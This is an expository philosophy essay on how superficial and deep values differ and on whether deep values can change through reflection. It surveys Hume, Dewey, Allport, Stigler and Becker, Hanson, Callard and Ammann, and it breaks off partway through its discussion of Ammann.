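# Superficial and deep values: whether human values are fixed by evolution or can be revised by reflection

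## What makes a value superficial or deep

A value, in the everyday sense that philosophers and psychologists start from, is something a person takes to be good and tends to act on, such as health, honesty or a friendship. Many values are superficial, meaning that they rest on another value and would lapse if the link between them broke. Someone who values a salary, for example, usually values what it buys, and would stop caring about it if money stopped buying anything. A deep value justifies other values and does not rest on a further one. A parent may value a salary because it pays for a child's schooling, and may have no further reason to give for wanting the child's life to go well.

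Superficial values change whenever people learn that a means does not work. The dispute is about deep values. On one view, natural selection built these into the human species, and thinking can only find better ways to serve them. On the opposing view, culture, experience and thought can change even a person's deepest values, perhaps for the better. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and evolutionary theorists have all taken sides, often with different ideas of what valuing is and what makes a value deep.

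### What it is to value something

Valuing something involves more than believing it is good. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler lists four elements of valuing, which Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, illustrates with opera. A person who values going to the opera believes that it is a good thing to do. She is open to certain emotions about it, such as ecstasy at the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* or disappointment when bad weather stops a performance. She experiences those emotions as appropriate. She also treats facts about opera as reasons when she decides how to spend her time or money.

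The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a shorter account of valuing in Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a podcast conversation with the economist Robin Hanson. She says that valuing something means being disposed to believe it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to feel things like loss, jealousy or anger about it. She gives square dancing as an example of belief without the other dispositions, because she is glad it exists but has no interest in doing it. Her article *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* also distinguishes valuing from merely caring. People who value something approve of their attachment to it, but people can also care about something they think badly of and wish they didn't care about it.

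Kubala argues that people can value something without believing it valuable, just as they can believe something valuable without valuing it. In his example, Rafael thinks professional football is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European championship, he starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the players, and feels frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He isn't ashamed of this, but he still doesn't think following football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala rejects the explanation that Rafael must unconsciously believe football is good, because the only evidence for that belief is the feelings and conduct it is supposed to explain. This seems right. If so, an argument that football is worthless could convince Rafael completely without changing how much he values it.

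### Instrumental, final, intrinsic and constitutive value

An instrumental value is something a person values because it helps bring about something else of value. A final value is something a person values for its own sake. Kubala's practical test for telling them apart is that people give up a merely instrumental value without any sense of loss if they can get the same goods another way. Callard used to buy and collect books. During college she realised that she cared about the ideas in them, and she now throws a book out after reading it and buys another copy if she wants to read it again.

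The philosopher Tenen notes that a person can value the same thing both for its own sake and for the sake of something else. For example, someone might start exercising for their health and come to enjoy it for its own sake. If exercise then turned out to do nothing for health, they would value it less but still value it for the pleasure.

"Intrinsic value" is a common but confusing name for final value. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that philosophers often conflate two contrasts. Final and instrumental goods differ in why people value them, while intrinsic and extrinsic goods differ in where their goodness comes from. A thing with intrinsic value has its goodness in itself, whatever its relations to anything else. In Langton's (2007) summary of Korsgaard's complaint, moral philosophy "has got into a mess" by missing the two contrasts.

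The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) collects cases in which something seems to be valuable for its own sake because of its relation to other things. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may prize for its own sake, though only because of its role in their lives. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which is precious because of its history, and history is a relation to other things. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) that, on the traditional view, valuing a thing for its own sake is the same as valuing it for the properties it has in itself. A defender of that view can redescribe the cases. W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century moral philosopher, would have placed the value in the fact that the pan plays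 its role, not in the pan itself.

A final value can still be superficial. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a memento, which people prize because it connects them to someone they care about. They value the connection in its own right, so the memento is not a means to anything. But if a woman treasures a ring as her grandmother's and then learns that the jeweller mixed up two rings, her attachment to it may well vanish, because it rested on her love for her grandmother. The ring had final value for her, but that value was superficial. The post allows for this by distinguishing things with final value that are themselves objects of ultimate concern from those that contribute to the value of something larger.

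A thing can also contribute to something larger by being part of it. James (2022) calls this constitutive value, the value a thing has because it is part of something that matters rather than a means to it. One of his examples is the reindeer of the Saami, which have value as part of a meaningful whole that is bound up with human well-being. If the Saami lost their reindeer but got the same meat and income from elsewhere, this would replace what the reindeer provide as a means, but the whole would still be missing a part. Constitutive values are therefore harder to give up than instrumental ones, even though both depend on something else.

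### Three tests of depth

People who call a value deep are usually judging it by what it justifies, how hard it is to change, or what process produced it.

The test of justification is to ask someone why they value something, then ask why again about each answer. Someone might say that helping a stranger is good because the stranger has needs, that meeting those needs is good because it makes the stranger's life better, and eventually that this just is good. Whether such a chain has to end is a separate problem. Reaching the end quickly is little evidence that a value is deep, though. Kubala describes valuing one particular trashy television show without being able to name anything good about it. The questions stop at once, and no other values depend on the answer. A deep value has to both end the questioning and support other values.

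A second difficulty with asking people about their values is that they tend to leave out those they have never had to defend. Hanson says he has become substantially less libertarian in the last few years. He had always assumed that his values were adaptive, meaning that a culture built on them could survive and spread. After learning how cultures change and die out, he noticed that the successful cultures of the past had not been very libertarian, and he found that he cared more about adaptiveness than about libertarianism. He had no occasion to rank the two before they came into conflict, and if asked for his deepest values ten years earlier, he might not have mentioned adaptiveness. He compares the case to water, which people hardly think about while it is plentiful.

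By the test of resistance, the harder a value is to change, the deeper it is. Callard relies on something like this test when she says that people who try to make their values consistent soon come up against what they more fundamentally value, and feel distaste at the thought of changing it. But being unwilling to change a value is different from being unable to. Many people would gladly lose their appetite for sweets but cannot. Someone who is unwilling to give up a belief in equal rights may still lose it after ten years among people who despise it.

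The test of origin classifies a value by whether it came from natural selection, from upbringing and culture, or from the person's own thinking. It is often paired with the idea that older values are deeper.

The tests can give very different results, as a taste for sugar shows. Infants like sweetness without being taught, and the taste presumably helped human ancestors find food rich in energy. It is old and hard to change, but it justifies very little beyond choices about food. A commitment to human rights is much more recent. The United Nations adopted its Universal Declaration in 1948, and even the older ideas behind it go back only a few centuries. Yet people appeal to human rights to justify fair trials, asylum for refugees and the ban on torture. Some would add that human rights rest on something further, such as dignity or the badness of suffering. The commitment would then not be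 the deepest value, but it would still justify far more than the taste for sugar does.

A value is deep if the rest of a person's values depend on it for their justification. A deep value may or may not also be evolved or hard to change. So evidence that a preference is ancient, or that nobody can give it up, doesn't show whether it is deep.

### Whether people value things "deep down"

All three tests assume that there is a fact about what a person values. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes two conceptions of valuing, and how well that assumption holds depends on which is right. On the surface-account, to value something is to have the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, to a sufficient degree. On the layer-account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. That state normally causes the dispositions, so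 they are evidence of the value but not part of it.

Their example is Barak, who is at first a devoted partner to Abby. Work, lost friendships and ill health wear him down. He begins to forget her needs, though he still makes some effort and tells her that he values their partnership. Later he becomes seriously depressed, and he shows and feels almost no devotion. He still sincerely says that he values the partnership. The surface-account implies that he no longer does. A defender of the layer-account can take his word as good evidence that the underlying state is still there. One might object that depression only masks Barak's dispositions, since they would return if a drug cured him. Jahn and Beck reply that the disposition to care for a partner's needs when not depressed is different from the disposition to care for them, and that Barak lacks the second.

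Both accounts apply equally to deep values, such as a parent's love, and superficial ones, such as a fondness for walks in the park. They disagree about what a value consists of, and therefore about whether the question of what someone values "deep down" always has an answer.

The surface-account gives no definite answer about Barak's middle period, when he has some of the dispositions and lacks others. He may be an in-between case. The same debate about belief suggests that the layer-account may not give a definite answer either, even though it treats a mental state as either present or absent. Suppose a teacher says that girls and boys can be equally good at mathematics, yet consistently underestimates the girls. The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum would say she has two conflicting beliefs, one that guides what she says and one that guides how she treats her pupils. If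 a person can hold two conflicting values in the same way, "deep down" does not pick out either of them.

Behavioural welfare economists try to measure how well off people are by recovering their true preferences from their inconsistent choices. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this approach assumes each person has an inner rational agent whose choices are distorted by their psychology, and that psychology gives no support for such an agent. Johanna Thoma defends part of the project by starting from people's more basic desires. But she accepts that these desires are sometimes too vague to determine a single correct ranking of options, in which case no measure of welfare can rank them all.

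Jahn and Beck do not choose between the accounts. They think the choice depends largely on whether people want the concept to explain behaviour or to encourage honest self-examination. They also point out that someone might adopt the surface-account because it promotes self-examination, apply it, and discover that she does not value self-examination at all. The uncertainty matters for any study of change, because a researcher who asks Barak what he values will record no change, while one who watches him at home will record a large one.

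### What it would mean for a deep value to change

A value is fixed if nothing people ordinarily experience, learn or think would change it. It is malleable if it can change in more than one direction, depending on experience, culture or thought. Sexual interest grows at puberty nearly everywhere, but that alone does not make it malleable, because the change follows a timetable. It also matters whether the value belongs to a person or a society. If children absorbed their values from the people around them and no adult's values ever changed, a society's values could still shift completely in a few generations.

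Reflective revision is a change of values that a person makes through reasoning or deliberate effort and endorses. Barak's decline would not qualify even on the surface-account, since he neither sought it nor welcomes it. Callard and Hanson disagree about how much does qualify. Hanson points out that people take on the values of those around them, and that films can have the same effect. He says that anyone who chooses companions or films with that in mind is changing their own values. Callard thinks this only sets off a process that changes values, much as taking a pill might. For her, changing one's own values properly means trying to appreciate things more fully for the value they have. The definition of reflective revision is broader than hers, because it includes changes brought about by Hanson's carefully chosen companions, provided that the person endorses the result.

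People who argue about whether "values can change" often confuse three questions: whether deep values change at all, whether a person can change one on purpose, and whether doing so can be an improvement. Evidence from history and psychology can show that deep values change without showing that people can change them on purpose, because a deep value might shift unintentionally through illness, ageing or new company. Showing that people can change deep values on purpose would not establish that doing so can be an improvement, since a person could deliberately train herself out of compassion and be pleased with the result.

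Evidence that values change cannot by itself settle whether they improve, since improvement needs a standard. Callard worries that any standard a person applies to her values will itself be one of her values, and so will go unexamined. Hanson replies that people always test some beliefs while relying on others, and nobody concludes from this that beliefs cannot improve. Callard grants that people can check one value against another in this way, but she doubts that such checking ever reaches the values that matter most to them, or tells them whether those are the right values to have.

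## How one value justifies another, and where the justification stops

Anyone who keeps asking why a person values something will eventually get no further answer. The best-known example is in the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals. A man exercises because he wants to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Hume adds that the man might instead say he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, and that it would be absurd to ask what he wants pleasure for.

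Hume thinks every chain of reasons must stop, because one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another. Aristotle had argued much the same near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, he says, the process would go on for ever and desire would be empty. Both arguments rely on the idea that a means gets its value from its end, so if every end were only a means to something further, none would have value.

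This doesn't show that all the chains stop at the same place. Elizabeth Anscombe complained in *Intention* (1957) that Aristotle seems to infer from "every chain stops somewhere" that "there is somewhere that every chain stops". Hume's two chains stop at pain and at pleasure, and he says that virtue is also desirable on its own account. Most people seem to have several stopping points. In *Intrinsic Values* (2018), the entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg reports asking Americans in a survey which of 60 things they valued for their own sake. 74% chose their own happiness, 69% the happiness of people they know, and 57% people's freedom to pursue what they choose.

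Greenberg warns that such figures should be treated with great caution. Someone may rule out spending a heap of gold coins and decide that she values it for its own sake, while still imagining melting it down for a statue of herself. People also invent chains of justification. Greenberg has heard people say that they have fun so that they won't burn out, or that they keep up friendships because friends help them improve the world. He doesn't believe them, and suspects that they are forcing several values into the one or two that their friends approve of or that fit their philosophy. People's answers to "why?" may therefore make their values seem much simpler than they are.

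Hume used his example to draw the stronger conclusion that reason does not determine where a chain of justification stops. People can discover by reasoning that exercise leads to health, but this discovery would leave someone who did not care about health indifferent to exercise. In Hume's view, a person's ends come from sentiment, which he traced to the "internal frame and constitution of animals". This makes deep values sound fixed by human nature, but that is a further claim, and the man's inability to say why he hates pain does little to support it.

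### What new evidence changes

Decision theorists have a formula for the part of valuing that Hume left to reason. The instrumental value of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the probability of each outcome times its worth:

V(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × W(outcome)

Suppose a woman swims to keep her back from hurting. On her own scale, a year without back pain is worth 100 and a year with it is worth 20. She thinks she has a 70% chance of a pain-free year if she swims and a 40% chance if she doesn't. Swimming has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, and not swimming has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. She swims because the 24-point gain is greater than the nuisance of cold mornings and chlorine, which she rates at 10.

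Then she reads about a large trial in which swimmers did hardly better than anyone else, and she cuts her estimate from 70% to 45%. Swimming now comes to 0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × 20 = 56, only 4 points more than staying in bed. The nuisance of swimming outweighs those 4 points, so she gives it up. She values swimming less than before, but she still values a year without pain at 100. Greenberg gives the example of money in a hyperinflation, when the chance that a banknote will buy food falls to almost zero.

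If she wants a healthy back mainly so that she can keep working as a nurse, she could use the same formula to calculate its worth of 100 from the outcomes of nursing. But she has to assign some worths without calculating them, and these correspond to Hume's stopping points.

The formula doesn't rule out evidence changing a final value. It specifies what a person should do given the worths she has, but not where she got them or whether thinking or experience could alter them. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further, proposing to explain behaviour by assuming that people's underlying tastes don't change.

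### Whether people can deliberate about ends

Aristotle says in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor takes healing as given and works out how to achieve it, and an orator does the same with persuasion.

Aristotle says we deliberate about what leads to our ends, not about the ends themselves. Some readers take this at face value, which puts him close to Hume. On their reading, upbringing and character give people their ends, and reason works out how to achieve them. They can cite his remark in Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics that virtue makes the goal right, while practical wisdom takes care of what leads to it. Others think that which ends are fixed depends on the decision being made. A doctor treating a patient doesn't ask whether to heal, but she might spend a year deciding whether to remain a doctor. Healing would then be open to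 question, and only her happiness, which Aristotle ranks above all other ends, would be fixed.

A third reading relies on the Greek phrase often translated as "means", which is closer to "the things towards the end" and can cover parts of an end as well as causes of it. People deliberate about what living well would consist of, though not about whether to live well. Aristotle's examples of the doctor and the orator better fit a narrow reading that covers only causes, but the wording allows the broad one, and he may not have clearly distinguished the two.

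The British philosopher David Wiggins defended the broad reading in the 1970s and based an account of deliberation on it. He argued that a person often starts with only a vague description of what she wants, such as an interesting career. She then has to decide what would count as an interesting career, rather than find out what would cause her to have one. Aurel Kolnai, a Hungarian-born philosopher, had already argued in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) that people who seem to be choosing between means are usually deciding how much their ends matter. Henry Richardson developed these ideas into a full theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), and called the step from a vague end to a precise one "specification". Whatever fulfils the precise end must also fulfil the vague one, and the added detail must be relevant to the vague end.

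Suppose a man who wants to be a good father is offered a well-paid job abroad. He could decide that being a good father means being at home while his children are small, or that it means paying for the education he never had. If he chooses to stay, being at home is part of being a good father, not something that causes him to become one later. He now has a different end from a man who made the opposite choice, though both first described their end in the same words.

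If what the man already cared about settled the matter, he only discovered what his end was. If it left both options open, his decision changed that end by adding something new. Cases of the second kind are surely common, since few people have views about fatherhood detailed enough to cover a job offer in Singapore. A follower of Hume can still suggest that some other desire, such as a dislike of moving, decided the matter. Richardson answers that a good specification makes a person's ends fit together better, an idea close to reflective equilibrium. But while specification can make the end of being a good father more precise, it cannot by itself give the man a reason to stop caring about it.

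### Dewey on ends and their costs

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that even this protected ends too much from criticism. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he borrowed a comic story from Charles Lamb's *A Dissertation upon Roast Pig*, in which a boy in ancient China discovers roast pork when a fire destroys his family's cottage and the pigs inside it. In Dewey's version, people like the taste so much that they keep building houses, shutting pigs in them and burning them down. Dewey says there would be nothing ridiculous in this if an end had its value entirely apart from the means, since the people got the roast pork they wanted. The procedure is absurd only because they destroyed a house to cook the pigs when they could have cooked them with less waste.

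The joke is a weak argument against Hume, because the villagers also want somewhere to live. Anyone using the expected-value formula would count the loss of the house as an outcome and conclude that burning it is a bad idea, without changing how much they value pork.

*Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates Dewey's view with an example. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. She decides that getting to the lake is less attractive than she had thought. In Dewey's view, she had no complete idea of her end until she knew what reaching it would involve and what would happen when she got there. Reaching the lake was her end, but it would also have been a means to what came next, which was meeting the bear.

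One objection is that she gives up the lake only because she is afraid of injury, and nothing made her reconsider that fear. Dewey accepts this, and says that judgment at some point reaches a "brute act of holding something dear". But she can later question something she holds dear without question today, perhaps because of what happened when she acted on it.

Dewey also denies that people have fixed the weights of their values before they make a decision. A man who usually cares more about price and durability than about style is buying a suit for job interviews, and he ends up giving style more weight than he ever has. The example seems too weak for Dewey's purpose, because a man who wants the job has an instrumental reason to look smart. It would count against Hume only if he left the shop caring more about style itself. Dewey thinks this happens, because noticing what is good about a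 thing changes how much a person likes it.

All this rests on Dewey's view that newborns have impulses but no desires. A hungry baby at first cries without any aim, and cries in order to be fed only after she notices that crying brings milk. What she comes to want depends partly on how her parents respond. If that is right, human motivation starts from tendencies that experience can direct in various ways, not from ready-made ends.

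Dewey therefore treats value judgments as something like predictions. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, explains that Dewey thinks they can be true or false in a practical sense. People test them by acting on them and seeing whether they value the results. But then the test depends heavily on whether people like what they get, which sounds like Hume again. Eames, in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive*, presents this difficulty as a dilemma for one reading of Dewey. If all valuing is immediate liking, the theory becomes subjectivism, and if all of it passes through thought, the theory becomes a form of idealism, with nothing outside thought to check it against. Dewey's best answer is probably the one he gave about the ditch, that some liking always goes unexamined but any particular liking can be examined.

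### How a means becomes an end

People also acquire new ends without deliberating about them. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport describes a man who went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker. He no longer needs the wages, yet he longs for the sea more than ever. Another example is a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays absorbed in the subject for life. Allport calls this functional autonomy, meaning that the new motive grew out of an older one but no longer depends on it.

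Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult interest to a handful of instincts. One of them, William McDougall, objected that if habits and skills turn into motives, people should be passionate about walking and getting dressed, since they have practised both for years. Allport replied that skills motivate people only while they are unfinished. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a learner driver is eager to drive, but the eagerness fades once the skill is automatic. Science, art and love can hold people's interest for a lifetime because they are never finished.

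The evidence is less impressive than the idea. Allport cites rats that learned a habit only when hungry and then often performed it when full. In another experiment, W. C. Olson irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid that made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, their ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats were still scratching and cleaning themselves a great deal. These are habits, and it would be odd to say that the rats valued scratching. Allport's cases of real attachment, like the sailor's, are mostly anecdotes, though they are convincing and most people could add their own.

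A follower of Hume might say that the banker simply enjoys the sea, so it is still a means to pleasure. By Kubala's test, the sea is merely instrumental if he would give it up without any sense of loss when he could get just as much pleasure from the opera. If he would miss it, he values it for its own sake, whatever first took him there. If the sea is now his reason for buying a boat and retiring to the coast, it has become a deep value, even though it began as a way to pay for food.

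People can keep pursuing a means without coming to value it for its own sake. Greenberg describes someone who goes into finance because he values autonomy and thinks money will give it to him. After thirty years of overwork, he realises that he has given up his autonomy to get rich. Greenberg calls this a value trap. The man stopped checking whether finance was still a means to autonomy, but he never came to value it as an end. When he does check, he feels cheated, unlike the banker gazing out to sea.

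The miser is harder to classify. Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century essayist, said that misers and people who think of nothing but their health both go wrong by "confounding the means with the end". Hume's exercising man could become one of these health obsessives in a few years. But a person who treasures something that used to be a means isn't always confused. The banker knows he no longer needs the sea, and many misers know they will never spend their money. The miser seems to go wrong by sacrificing so much else for it.

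The psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, offers a mathematical model of how means might turn into ends. The bottom level consists of basic values, which are experiences that feel good or bad without any learning, such as food, pain, social esteem and the sight of someone else suffering. The top level consists of ultimate values, which are general aims that a person pursues in every setting. "Ultimate" in this sense is not quite the same as deep. The middle level consists of the specific things that serve an ultimate value in a particular setting.

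His example is Alexander the Great, choosing between conquest, philosophy and a life of luxury. Rigoli gives each of them a chance of bringing reward in three settings:

| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Palace | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Agora (public square) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If Alexander expects to spend equal time in each setting, his average chance of reward is about 0.73 for conquest and about 0.37 each for philosophy and luxury. These averages come from the same expected-value formula, with reward worth 1 and punishment worth 0, but here Alexander is choosing a value instead of an act. The model then calculates the probability of each ultimate value, given that he obtains reward. If all three start out equally attractive, the probabilities are 0.5 for conquest and 0.25 for each of the others. Rigoli's figures are 0.7 for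 conquest, 0.1 for philosophy and 0.2 for luxury, so his Alexander must have favoured conquest from the start.

Once Alexander has settled on conquest, he pursues it everywhere. Even in the palace, where he would do better to drink, he spends his time talking nobles into the next campaign. Rigoli suggests that brains evolved to work like this because following one good rule is simpler than recalculating in every new place. He also thinks the choice of what to value is unconscious, so Alexander experiences conquest as worthwhile in itself and doesn't know that he chose it for the admiration.

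Rigoli's model combines the two sides of the dispute about deep values. In the model, basic values are more or less the same in everyone, while ultimate values vary with technology, social structure and what other people admire. The model also distinguishes how a person justifies a value from how they came to hold it. If someone asked Alexander why he eats, he would say that he needs to be fit for battle, so conquest justifies food. But he came to value conquest because he valued food and admiration.

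Rigoli proposes the model but reports no new experiment to test it. He acknowledges that it reduces all basic values to reward and punishment, says little about how people learn the probabilities, and assumes that each person has a single ultimate value. That last assumption is hard to reconcile with Greenberg's survey. The model also leaves unclear how easily Alexander would drop conquest if it stopped being rewarding. If he would drop it quickly, it was a superficial value. Rigoli seems to expect the opposite, since he notes that people sometimes die for their ethical values.

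### A foundation, a web or an open chain

On Hume's picture, a few foundational values need no justification, and they justify all the others. A person can still learn that she was wrong about which values are foundational, or find that two of them conflict. But an argument can give her a reason to drop a foundational value only by appealing to another one.

The regress argument shows that at any given time a person holds some values without a further reason, but not that these are always the same values. Assuming that they are would repeat the mistake Anscombe found in Aristotle. At twenty, a woman might want to be admired and have no further reason for wanting it. By fifty, she might have stopped caring about admiration and want her students to do well, again for no further reason. To show that the foundation is permanent, Hume also needs his claim that human nature fixes the values at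 which justification stops, and that claim requires evidence about human nature.

Values might also support one another in a web, with none at the bottom. Someone might value honesty partly because friendships depend on it, and value her friends partly because she can be honest with them. Hume doesn't consider this possibility. But values can't get all their support from one another. If she wanted exercise only for the sake of health, and health only so that she could exercise, she would have no reason to pursue either. Each value in the web needs some appeal of its own, which the others then strengthen or weaken. Even her deepest values are then open to revision. If loyalty to her family keeps leading her to hire incompetent cousins, and she also cares about fairness, she may have to revise one value or the other. But a cruel person's values can fit together as well as a kind person's, and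 making them fit better might only make him more thoroughly cruel.

Dewey's chain of justification has no fixed end. People revise a value when acting on it gets them into difficulty, and they rely on their other values to do so. Over a lifetime they could replace all of their values, though never all at once, and they would never finish revising them. This seems closest to how people change their minds about what matters. Its weakness is that it depends on something going wrong. A landowner who lives comfortably off forced labour may never meet a difficulty that makes him reconsider. Dewey would tell him to look at the consequences for everyone, including the labourers, but the landowner would see those consequences as a problem only if he already cared about the labourers a little.

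## The claim that only superficial values change

If Dewey is right, a person could replace all of her values over a lifetime. Many economists assume nearly the opposite, that a person's deepest preferences stay the same and only her ways of satisfying them change. On this view, a man who loses his religion, takes up opera or stops eating meat is pursuing the same deep values in a different way, because he has learned something or his circumstances have changed.

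Some changes are clearly superficial, as when the woman with the bad back gave up swimming. The claim becomes controversial when its defenders extend it to every change, including what people describe as falling in love with music or losing their faith.

### Stigler and Becker on stable tastes

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) is the best-known defence of the claim. Stigler and Becker take the old maxim that there is no disputing about tastes to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are not argued about because they don't change and are the same for everyone. The usual reading is that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker argue that when people's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes and never explain it by a change in tastes.

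This only works with a broad notion of price. In Stigler and Becker's model, a household gets no utility directly from the things it buys. It combines them with time and skill to produce the basic goods it cares about:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ)

Here U is utility, Zᵢ is the amount of a basic good, Xᵢ is what the household buys to produce it, tᵢ is the time it spends, S is its skill and Yᵢ is anything else that helps. A birthday party, for example, takes a cake, an afternoon and some skill at entertaining children. Basic goods aren't sold in shops, but each has a "shadow price", which is what the household must give up to produce one more unit. A household that gets better at producing a basic good lowers its shadow price, even if shop prices don't fall.

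The main example in Stigler and Becker's paper is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that his taste stays the same while his skill as a listener grows. In their account, how much he appreciates music depends on his skill and the time he spends listening, and his skill depends on his past listening and his education.

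Suppose a woman divides ten free hours a week between music and gardening. An hour in the garden gives her one unit of enjoyment. An hour of music gives her S units of appreciation, where S is her skill. Her utility function is U = √M + √Z, where M is her appreciation of music and Z is her enjoyment of the garden. The square roots mean that each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. She does best by giving 10S/(1 + S) hours to music:

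| Stage | Appreciation per hour (S) | Time needed for one unit | Hours of music | Total appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.25 | 4 hours | 2 | 0.5 |
| After some years | 1 | 1 hour | 5 | 5 |
| Experienced listener | 4 | 15 minutes | 8 | 32 |

Her utility function has stayed the same, although her listening has quadrupled and her friends would say she has fallen in love with music. Appreciation now takes her less time and effort to produce, so she produces more of it.

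The woman in this example ignores the future. In the full model, a beginner knows that listening now will make her a better listener later. The shadow price of appreciation is therefore w/MP − A, where w is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save her later. Because A lowers the price, a far-sighted beginner would listen for more than two hours.

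Greater skill doesn't always lead to more listening. It does here because the woman's demand for appreciation is elastic, which means that when appreciation takes less time, she wants so much more of it that she listens longer. If her utility function were instead U = −1/M − 1/Z, she would listen for 6 hours 40 minutes as a beginner, 5 hours after some years, and 3 hours 20 minutes once experienced. Her skill would give her plenty of appreciation in less time, and she would spend the time saved in the garden.

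Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction by reversing the music model. The basic good is euphoria, and using heroin makes euphoria harder to produce later, so the addict gets less of it. If his demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that he cuts back only a little as it gets harder to produce, he takes more and more heroin to make up part of the loss. His utility function doesn't have to change for his heroin use to rise.

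They explain other apparent changes of taste similarly. Advertising changes what buyers believe a product will do for them, and the new belief is sometimes false. People who follow fashion want social distinction, and a jacket stops providing it when everyone has one. Old people adopt new ways more slowly than the young because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning them, not because they are less flexible by nature.

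The point about old people is plausible. A man who emigrates at seventy may sensibly decide not to learn the language. But the music example shows that Stigler and Becker count even large changes in a person as compatible with constant tastes. A woman who is now close to tears during a quartet that used to bore her has new emotions and new reasons to spend her evenings at concerts. On Scheffler's or Callard's account of valuing, she has come to value the music, while Stigler and Becker count the same change as skill. Their utility function could stay fixed for life while the person's values, in the ordinary sense, changed a great deal.

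Stigler and Becker say that their hypothesis of constant tastes can't be proved directly, and that economists should judge it by how useful its predictions are. They call it trivial in one respect, because adopting it only means applying the usual methods of economics as widely as possible. It is therefore more a research policy than a discovery about people, and it can be a good policy even if tastes sometimes change.

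### Hanson's argument from decision theory

Robin Hanson argues for a similar conclusion from the theory of rational choice. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he lists changes he has seen in his lifetime, including the expectation that parents give their children far more attention, the decline of religion and patriotism, and much greater acceptance of homosexuality. In standard decision theory, agents who learn something new update their beliefs but not their preferences. Hanson accepts this theory and also thinks people in some sense choose whether to adopt their culture's new values. He concludes that the "values" they changed were only subgoals, serving deeper values that stayed the same.

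Hanson finds it hard to say what those deeper values are. New information doesn't obviously explain the changes, because people of his age heard the arguments for the new values long ago and rejected them. He suggests that each person may just want the respect of their associates and adopt whatever values earn it. A man who was proud of his military service in 1960 and kept quiet about it in 1975 might have wanted his associates' respect in both years.

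Hanson himself has doubts about this. He says a wish for respect could guide an individual but not a whole community, and he suspects that few people would openly embrace it. It is also unclear why people who move to another culture take on the priorities of its prestigious members. He wonders whether this means everyone already shares one global idea of prestige, but says he doesn't know. Readers of Overcoming Bias have raised further problems with the related suggestion that the deep value is status. One objected that this doesn't explain why a society gives high status to some things and not others. Another pointed out that someone who imitates a master furniture maker may simply want to make better furniture.

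What causes a value can also differ from what justifies it. A woman who came to support gay marriage would probably explain why by talking about fairness or about a couple she knows. Her friends' approval may have swayed her without her knowing it, as admiration swayed Rigoli's Alexander. But if she wouldn't accept "my friends approve" as a reason, the wish for respect would be a powerful motive for her support but wouldn't justify it, so it wouldn't be the deep value on which her support rests.

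Hanson's argument also depends heavily on its first premise. Standard decision theory, like the expected-value formula, takes preferences as given and doesn't show that they never change. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, complains that economics has largely ignored the possibility that they do. One of Hanson's readers suggested that the theory's "values" may not be what people ordinarily call values. If so, the theory could be correct about its own "values" even if people's ordinary values changed all the time. In a podcast episode that he and Callard released in December 2025, Hanson concedes that standard decision theory assumes values don't change, and that they clearly do.

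### Ammann's case for malleable values

Nora Ammann (2023) defends the opposite view in *Premise one*, an essay on how human values change. She counts something as a genuine change of value only if it affects how a person reasons and acts and could have gone another way. Her character Clara at first thinks honesty means not knowingly saying false things, but later decides that it also rules out deceiving people by other means. Clara might instead have formed a view about white lies, or about whether it matters if an honest person is tempted to lie. Because her idea of honesty could have developed in any of these directions, Ammann says it changed rather than merely unfolded.

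Ammann then considers the objection that only shallow values change. Someone who likes chocolates and believes a yellow box contains some will want the box. When she learns that it is empty, she stops wanting it but likes chocolates as much as before. Perhaps every change of values is like this. For example, Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and eventually loves it. A defender of constant values could say that Garry wanted pleasure all along and has discovered another way to get it.

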